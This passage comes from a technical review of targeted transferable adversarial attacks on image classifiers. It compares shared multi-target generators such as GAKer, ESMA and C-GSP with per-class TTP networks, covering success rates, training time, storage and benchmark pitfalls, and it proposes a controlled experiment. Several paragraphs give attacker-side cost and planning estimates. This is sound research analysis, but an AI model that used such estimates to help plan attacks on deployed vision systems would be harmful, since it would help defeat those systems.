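Eight targets put little strain on a shared generator. The comparison by Sun and colleagues is more demanding because their GAKer network trained on 200 classes. Training 200 TTP networks would have cost too much, so they drew ten of the classes at random, trained one TTP network for each and tested GAKer on the same ten. They also trained C-GSP and ESMA on all 200 classes and ran the iterative attack SU. The averages cover seven victims for each surrogate:

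| Attack | Tested on | ResNet-50 surrogate | DenseNet-121 surrogate | VGG-19 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP, ten networks | 10 classes | 52.9% | 60.1% | 28.2% |
| GAKer, one network | 10 classes | 60.7% | 54.6% | 15.8% |
| GAKer, one network | 200 classes | 53.3% | 44.9% | 16.0% |
| ESMA, one network | 200 classes | 56.5% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| C-GSP, one network | 200 classes | 35.6% | 29.8% | 15.4% |
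| SU, no generator | 200 classes | 41.7% | 31.8% | 11.9% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the shared GAKer network beat TTP on six of the seven victims, losing only on ViT. With DenseNet-121 it lost on five, and with VGG-19 on all seven. Averaged over the three surrogates, TTP's ten separate networks were 3.4 points ahead. GAKer's abstract claims an advantage of about 4.23 points over other generators on seen classes, but GAKer has no such advantage over TTP.

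The TTP results are not comparable with those for 200 classes, because the ten classes seem easier than average. With ResNet-50, GAKer scored 7.4 points higher on the ten than on all 200, and with DenseNet-121 it scored 9.7 points higher. Sun and colleagues give no separate ten-class results for ESMA and C-GSP, so neither can be compared fairly with TTP here.

The results with VGG-19 as the surrogate are the best hint that sharing one generator among many classes hurts performance. C-GSP trains with cross-entropy, ESMA matches easy samples and GAKer matches feature vectors, yet all three average between 15.4% and 16.3%. TTP reached 28.2% on the ten classes, which were no easier for GAKer with this surrogate. On VGG-19 itself, TTP reached 98.2% and GAKer 93.8%, so most of the loss arises in transfer to other models.

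TTP's lead could also come from its training method, which matches output distributions and perturbs augmented copies of the images. In the earlier test by Gao and colleagues, with VGG-19 as the surrogate, one ESMA network with ten targets beat ten TTP networks. Perhaps sharing a network hurts performance with 200 classes but not with ten. Gao and colleagues may also have undertrained TTP.

ESMA may also have been undertrained. It reached only 81.5% on the DenseNet-121 surrogate, compared with about 90% for C-GSP and GAKer, and it transferred worse than C-GSP, which it had beaten easily with ten targets. Sun and colleagues trained each shared generator for 20 epochs. If an epoch covered all of ImageNet, ESMA perturbed about 128,000 images towards each class, just over a third of the 351,000 in its own paper.

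C-GSP also did worse than SU, an iterative attack, with two of the three surrogates. It had done far better than SU on the eight-class test with Inception-v3, so a shared generator's advantage over iterative attacks depends on both the surrogate and the number of targets.

### What separate networks cost

Sun and colleagues timed each method's training on one graphics card. A TTP network, which covers a single class, takes 13.1 hours. Training a 200-class generator for 20 epochs takes 74 hours with C-GSP, 132 with GAKer and 136 with ESMA. If they trained the networks in their comparison at these settings, the ten TTP networks took 131 hours in total to cover ten classes, almost the same time as GAKer took to cover 200.

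An attacker with fewer than about ten targets therefore saves no training time with GAKer or ESMA, and one with fewer than six saves none with C-GSP. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes on one card takes about 18 months with TTP and about four weeks with five ESMA generators. But TTP's separate networks can train in parallel, so an attacker with 100 cards could finish them all in less than six days.

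Storage is a weaker argument for sharing than papers on multi-target generators tend to suggest. At four bytes per parameter, a TTP network takes up about 31 megabytes, so a thousand of them would take up about 31 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Masked fine-tuning no longer saves storage, since every target has its own full network again, and whether it saves training is debatable. Fang and colleagues claim it saves over 100 epochs for eight classes. The shared network takes 10 epochs and the eight copies take another 40 in total, compared with 160 for eight networks trained for 20 epochs each.

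But the two methods' epochs differ in length. TTP's original recipe uses 50,000 photographs per epoch, so eight networks perturb 8 million photographs, not counting augmented versions. CGNC uses all of ImageNet, and the shared network and its copies perturb about 60 million. The claimed saving holds only if the per-class networks also train on all of ImageNet, as Fang and colleagues indicate they did in their experiments.

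Fine-tuning still suits an attacker who wants a broad choice of targets and higher success on a few of them. The shared network covers every class, and the attacker fine-tunes specialists only for those few. Making a specialist for each of the 1,000 classes would take 5,000 epochs in total, with about six times as many photographs per class as TTP's original recipe.

### The 2026 benchmark

A common benchmark could remove the disagreements over baselines. Wang and colleagues published one in February 2026 that covers over a hundred transfer attacks, but the only targeted generators it includes are TTP, M3D and AIM. It has no results for C-GSP, ESMA, CGNC, GAKer or 2D-TGAF, and it does not compare shared generators with separate ones.

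With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, M3D beat TTP, another per-class method, by 25 points on average over seven ordinary victims. That gap is larger than any difference above between shared and separate networks, except those on adversarially trained victims. A shared generator that beats TTP may therefore still lose to a good per-class method.

L2T, an iterative attack that transforms the image before computing each gradient, averaged 77.6% on the same seven victim models, compared with M3D's 61.9%. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks of different kinds directly, because an attacker can combine them. Even so, L2T's result weakens the old argument that only generators achieve strong targeted transfer.

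The benchmark's overall averages need careful reading because they include the surrogate and five defended victims. M3D's overall average is 46.8%. It succeeded on 80.2% of attempts against HGD, a network that cleans the image first, but on at most 3.5% against each of the other four defences.

Wang and colleagues also point out some sources of unfair comparison. The standard ResNet weights in the torchvision software library have changed, and the newer ones are more robust, so two groups that report attacking "ResNet-50" may have attacked different networks. Some researchers also test perturbed images with unrounded pixel values, whereas a real attacker usually has to save the images as files first, which rounds the values. They also ask researchers to report how much computation their methods use.

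### An experiment that would isolate sharing

A controlled experiment would use one architecture, such as CGNC's, with the same loss, masks and output stage throughout. The separate generators would keep the input for the condition but always receive the same class. To distinguish the effect of sharing from that of training time, the experiment needs at least two training budgets:

| Total training | One shared generator | Eight separate generators |
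|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 10 epochs, spread over eight targets | 1.25 epochs each |
| 80 epochs | 80 epochs, spread over eight targets | 10 epochs each |

Within each row, every target gets the same number of photographs whether it shares a generator or has its own. If the shared generator does worse than the separate ones in both rows, sharing itself causes some of the loss. If it does worse only when the separate generators get 10 epochs each and it gets 10 in total, the cause is too little training.

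Eight separate networks also have eight times as many parameters in total as one shared network of the same design. Adding a wider shared network to the comparison would show whether a deficit comes from limited capacity. If the wider network did no better, interference between the targets would be a more likely cause.

The next step would be to train shared generators on 50 and 200 classes, with the training per class held constant, and still test them on the original eight. Earlier curves of success against the number of classes also changed the test classes or the training per class. With both fixed, any decline on the eight targets would have to come from the added classes.

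The test should use several surrogates, because GAKer's result against TTP reversed between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and it should be published with the exact weights of every victim. It also needs repeated training runs, because none of these comparisons reports how much success varies from run to run. With 8,000 attacks per victim, the random choice of images adds a standard error of only about 0.6 points if the attacks are independent.

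The computing time would be manageable. At the 3.7 hours per epoch that Sun and colleagues measured for C-GSP, filling the four cells of the table would take about 670 hours on one GPU. Repeating this for three surrogates with three runs each would take about 6,000 hours, less than half the time needed to train TTP for every ImageNet class.

A version that starts from the existing CGNC network would take much less compute. The network's eight specialists received 40 epochs of masked fine-tuning in total. Training the shared network for another 40 epochs with the same masks, on all eight targets, would show how much of its 10 to 17 point deficit remains.
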